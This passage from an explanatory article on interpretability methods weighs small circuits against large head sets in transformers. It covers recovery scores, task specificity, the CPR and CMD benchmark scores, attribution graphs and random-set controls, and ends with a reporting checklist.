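The sufficient set also has a weakness, since a set with a higher score may give the model's answer less often on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges or heads. It scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the higher-scoring circuit gave the model's answer less often in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

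Part of this disagreement comes from using two different measures. A circuit can match the model's probabilities closely overall and still get the top answer wrong when two answers are almost tied. Some of the gaps were also tiny. In one comparison on the indirect-object task, the average gap was 0.33 percentage points, or one answer out of 300 (100 test prompts with three replacements each). But other gaps were large. When Geng and colleagues scored circuits for the year task by setting everything outside them to zero, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs it was worse by an average of 26 points.

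Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong preference to the replaced signals, which give the kept components inputs they never receive in the intact model. In 100 persistent cases they selected, restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference 96 times. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the wrong preference, though the selected cases may not be typical. Their check on new prompts also replaced everything outside the circuit, so it can't show which circuit better describes the model in normal use.

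A researcher shouldn't prefer a set with 92% recovery to one with 90% based on that score alone. A difference between 45% and 92% can justify a preference, because it is far larger than most of these errors.

### A large circuit may not belong to its task

A second objection to large circuits is that many of their components may be useful for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks in five models of up to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

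A circuit is consistent if the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 4% | 29.4 points |

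The circuits of heads and MLPs were highly consistent across prompts, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same types. But they were hardly specific to a task. The circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Neurons were much more specific, but few of them recurred across prompts.

The results depended heavily on the scoring method. With a second method, the extra loss for heads and MLPs was 5.4 points, so those circuits were somewhat more specific. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, which was lower than the overlap between the first method's circuits for two different tasks. Someone comparing circuits from separate papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

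Li and Subramani tested removal but not sufficiency. Their finding probably still extends to sufficient sets, because a set that has to work while everything else is replaced must include any general-purpose parts the task depends on. The problem may be smaller for sets made only of heads. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits of all six tasks were MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task.

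The 40-head set might therefore recover 92% partly because it includes heads that the model needs for any prompt. The researcher could test this by removing the set and measuring how much performance drops on unrelated tasks. If it drops as much as on the original task, the set may still be sufficient, but it would be wrong to call it "the circuit for this task".

### Describing what the heads have in common

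When no head stands out, a paper can describe what the heads share instead of listing them. Gao and Gao recommend this for the roughly ninety heads that read labels in Qwen3-4B. They describe the group by the residual-stream direction it reads or writes, and test that direction against random ones.

The measurements support treating these heads as a group. A single reader head attends slightly more to labels whose examples match the query. This preference is 0.2 to 0.4 nats, while a head's attention varies by about 0.5 nats from label to label for other reasons. Each head therefore does a weak version of the same job. A paper that named only the top three would describe a sample of the group, and the choice of three would give little information about the mechanism.

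*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the head is always the right unit. It splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts and finds that most of the parts used for attention queries and keys have some weight in every head of their layer. A single operation may therefore span several heads. The paper calls this indirect evidence, since a part can have weight in a head without doing anything important there.

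The weakness of this approach is that a direction can describe very little of what the heads write. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, the three main heads write towards the embedding of the complete word, but their average cosine similarity with it is only 0.053. A vector with that similarity has about 0.3% of its squared length in that direction. The amount written along the direction still moderately predicts whether the model assembles the word, but it would be wrong to say that the heads write the word's embedding. A paper that describes heads by a direction should also report how much of their output lies along it.

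A single recovery figure can also hide the fact that some heads support a behaviour while others oppose it. When Gao and Gao removed 24 heads that oppose the most recent label in Qwen3-4B, the margin nearly tripled, rising by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 nats when they removed 24 random heads. A set containing both readers and these opposing heads could have a modest net effect even though each group has a large one.

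### Why a curve is better than a threshold

Papers often report the smallest circuit that passes some threshold, and the studies described so far have used 70%, 75%, 90% and 95%, among others. Suppose the researcher with 1,152 heads also tested sets of other sizes:

| Heads kept | 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 45% | 68% | 89% | 92% | 93% |

The same model yields a 20-head circuit with a threshold of 85% and a 40-head circuit with a threshold of 90%. The full row is more informative because it shows that the first 20 heads account for most of the behaviour and that going from 40 to 80 heads adds almost nothing.

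Thresholds can also affect comparisons between models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs and ranked several training methods by the size of the resulting circuits. The ranking changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, turn the whole curve into a score. Let $f(k)$ be the normalised recovery of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's edges. The benchmark tests ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and calculates two areas:

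$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so zero is best and overshooting makes the score worse. If recovery never exceeds 1, the two scores add up to 1 and contain the same information.

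CPR and CMD differ when some circuits have a recovery above 1. Suppose two methods both reach a recovery of 1 with 10% of the edges. The first stays at 1, while the second rises to 1.6 at 50% and returns to 1 for the full model. With straight lines between these points, the first method has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05. The second has a CPR of 1.22 and a CMD of 0.32, which is better on CPR but worse on CMD.

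Mueller and colleagues argue that both scores are legitimate because researchers have different aims. CPR suits researchers looking for the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD suits those trying to explain everything the model does to produce it, including the parts that make it worse. But if the aim determines the score, an author can choose the aim after seeing which score looks better. Readers may also use the circuit for something the author never considered. Reporting both scores solves most of this problem.

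### What the benchmark results show

Neither score gives much weight to very small circuits. Half of the range of $k$ lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, so circuits of those sizes get half of the weight. Suppose one method first recovers the behaviour at 1% of the edges and another at 5%, and neither recovers any of it at the smaller sizes tested. Their CMD scores differ by less than 0.03, although one circuit is five times as large as the other. The scores need no threshold, but they still depend on a choice about how much each size should count. For a short route, the left end of the curve matters most, so a paper should show the curve as well as the area.

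*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. The table compares two of them with one of the strongest earlier methods, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. The first of the new methods combines several ways of scoring edges. The second drops edges whose scores change sign when the training data are resampled, and changes how it selects the remaining edges.

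| Method | Names, GPT-2 small: CMD / CPR | Names, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The combined scores have the best CPR on all three tests, and the stable-edge method has the better CMD on the two tests with names. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, a simpler gradient method had a CMD of 0.09, which is better than the stable-edge method's 0.45. The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task, so other methods may since have done better.

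The two scores in a cell of the table may come from different circuits. An average recovery of 2.43 means an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43, so the circuits behind that CPR can't also have a CMD of 0.03. The method must have selected different circuits for the two scores. This is reasonable, since the scores serve different purposes, but it means a method can do well on both without having found a single circuit that does.

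The benchmark also puts broad head sets at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues count a whole head as all of its outgoing edges, so including one adds a lot to a circuit's measured size. On the names task in GPT-2 small, methods that chose whole components had a CMD of 0.24 to 0.36, while the corresponding edge methods had 0.03. This gap reflects how the rule counts heads more than whether the chosen heads matter.

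A good score doesn't prove that a method has found the right mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method picked out its edges. On a scale where 1 is perfect, patching every edge individually scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. Yet the same method had an almost perfect CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small. They suggest that it did poorly on the known circuit because it used fewer examples and tested each edge separately.

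### Publishing what a small graph leaves out

Researchers can make a circuit small enough to read and still report how much they removed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which map the steps behind one prediction on one prompt. The nodes are mainly features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as "this is an acronym".

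Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses these features. In their 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. For the prompt under study, they then add the replacement's errors back in as separate nodes and freeze the attention patterns, so the result matches the original output exactly by construction. This match is not evidence that the features work as the original MLPs do, so they also change features and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some exceptions.

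The complete graph can have millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, far more than a three-head route. But a reader knows roughly how much explained behaviour was lost in pruning, and the error nodes show where the features failed to capture what the MLPs did.

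The 20% doesn't include what the method loses by freezing attention. The graph shows what information moves from one position to another, but not why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

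Freezing attention would remove the most important step from some circuits. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads matter because they shift the name movers' attention away from "John". A graph with frozen attention would show "Mary" being copied to the output, but not why the model copied "Mary" rather than "John". A percentage for the pruned part is therefore useful only if the paper also reports which effects were outside the graph from the start.

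### What one random set can show

The chosen set recovered 92% of the effect, and the random set of 40 heads recovered 8%. These figures add up to 100% only by coincidence. The gap is large, but it depends on a single random set, and another might have given a very different result.

*Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of how models that process speech keep track of speakers, shows how much results can vary between random sets. In one model, the experimenters drew five random sets of 29 heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set. When they used each set to steer the model's answers, accuracy ranged from 1% to 65%. Roughly doubling the size of the sets halved this spread in the same model but more than doubled it in another, so larger sets don't necessarily give more consistent results.

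A control is stronger when it has more comparison sets and matches them more closely to the chosen heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared its chosen heads with 200 sets from the same layers, matched on six properties, including where each head attends, how much it writes and how far it writes towards the repeated name. The chosen heads had an effect of 1.09, while the controls ranged from −0.02 to 0.06. Unlike a purely random control, this comparison rules out the possibility that any heads with similar attention and output would have done as well.

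Removing chosen heads can hurt a task much more than removing random heads, even if the effect isn't specific to that task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) chose five heads using one set of prompts and tested their removal on another. The damage to a copying task averaged 0.41 nats per head, and none of 1,000 random draws matched it. But removing the same heads also hurt arithmetic. The damage to copying was only 0.14 nats larger, a difference within the range for random heads. The paper therefore concludes that part of the damage may be general disruption.

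How a study breaks ties can also affect which heads it reports. Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.67 between the top ten heads of two models. Many heads had the same score, and the software had broken these ties by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. If many heads tie for the last places in a 40-head set, researchers should report the ties, because the list is then partly arbitrary.

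### Three heads or forty?

The choice in the invented case depends on what the paper wants to claim.

To explain the algorithm, the route should come first, because it is the part with identifiable steps. The paper also has to say how the other 37 heads relate to it. Subtracting 45% from 92% doesn't show that they contribute 47%. The researcher can instead restore the clean outputs of those 37 heads while holding the three at their corrupted outputs:

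| Recovery from the 37 heads | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 47% | The two groups contribute separately, and the 37 heads need an explanation of their own |
| About 90% | The 37 heads pass on the route's signal or duplicate it |
| About 0% | The 37 heads help only when the route is working |

In the second case, the researcher can separate the two possibilities with one more test, restoring the three heads and letting the others recompute. If recovery rises from 45% to about 90%, the 37 heads are passing on the route's signal, and the three-head account explains much more than the 45% recovery indicated. If recovery stays at 45%, the 37 heads get their signal from somewhere else.

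Neither recovery figure is enough to find a point of intervention. Both show what the heads can restore, but someone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know how altering the heads in the intact model affects it. Self-repair might make the three heads a poor target, and a head earlier in the model might control more of the behaviour than either group. Altering three heads may well cause fewer side effects than altering 40, but this has to be measured. The paper should therefore report the effect of the actual intervention on the behaviour and on several unrelated tasks.

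The broad set is the better starting point for predicting behaviour after damage, but 92% recovery in an otherwise undamaged model doesn't show that it is complete. The researcher should also search for dormant backups with the three heads removed, and add any to the set. The researcher can then use the circuit to predict the effects of several removals, and report how the predictions compare with the model's behaviour. The test is more convincing if the researcher chose the removals before seeing the results.

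Neither circuit shows that no other route exists. A set that recovers 92% doesn't limit the alternatives to the remaining 8%, because a different set might also recover 92%. Removing the three heads gives better evidence. If the margin falls all the way to its corrupted level, and removing matched heads lowers it much less, then no other route could do the task without the three heads on these prompts. A search that penalises overlap with the known circuit would add to this evidence if it found no alternative. Even then, the paper should report only that none was found, since a different search might still find one.

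### What to report

Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state which graph they report, how they extracted it, where they set the threshold, how they broke ties and which controls they used. A paper that has measured both a short route and a broad set should report:

- Unit: whether the circuit consists of heads, edges or neurons, whether it separates token positions, and whether the MLPs kept running.
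- Prompts: the clean and corrupted versions, how many there were, and which difference between them the circuit is supposed to explain.
- Reference value: what replaced the removed activations, with results for at least one other reasonable choice.
- Route share: how much the route recovers, and which other components the experiment froze or allowed to recompute.
- Set share: recovery at several sizes, along with the difference from the full model in nats, so that overshooting is visible.
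- Remainder: how much of the effect neither explanation covers, whether the omitted heads help or oppose the answer, and what the method could not measure, such as the reasons for an attention pattern.
- Controls: the range of results for many matched random sets, a separate control for the route, and the effect on unrelated tasks.
- Held-out test: results on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads, preferably including some with a different format.
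- Wording: a claim no stronger than the experiments. For the invented case, a paper could write: "A route through three heads recovers 45% of the effect with the other heads held fixed. A set of 40 heads recovers 92%. We have not tested whether other sets would do as well."
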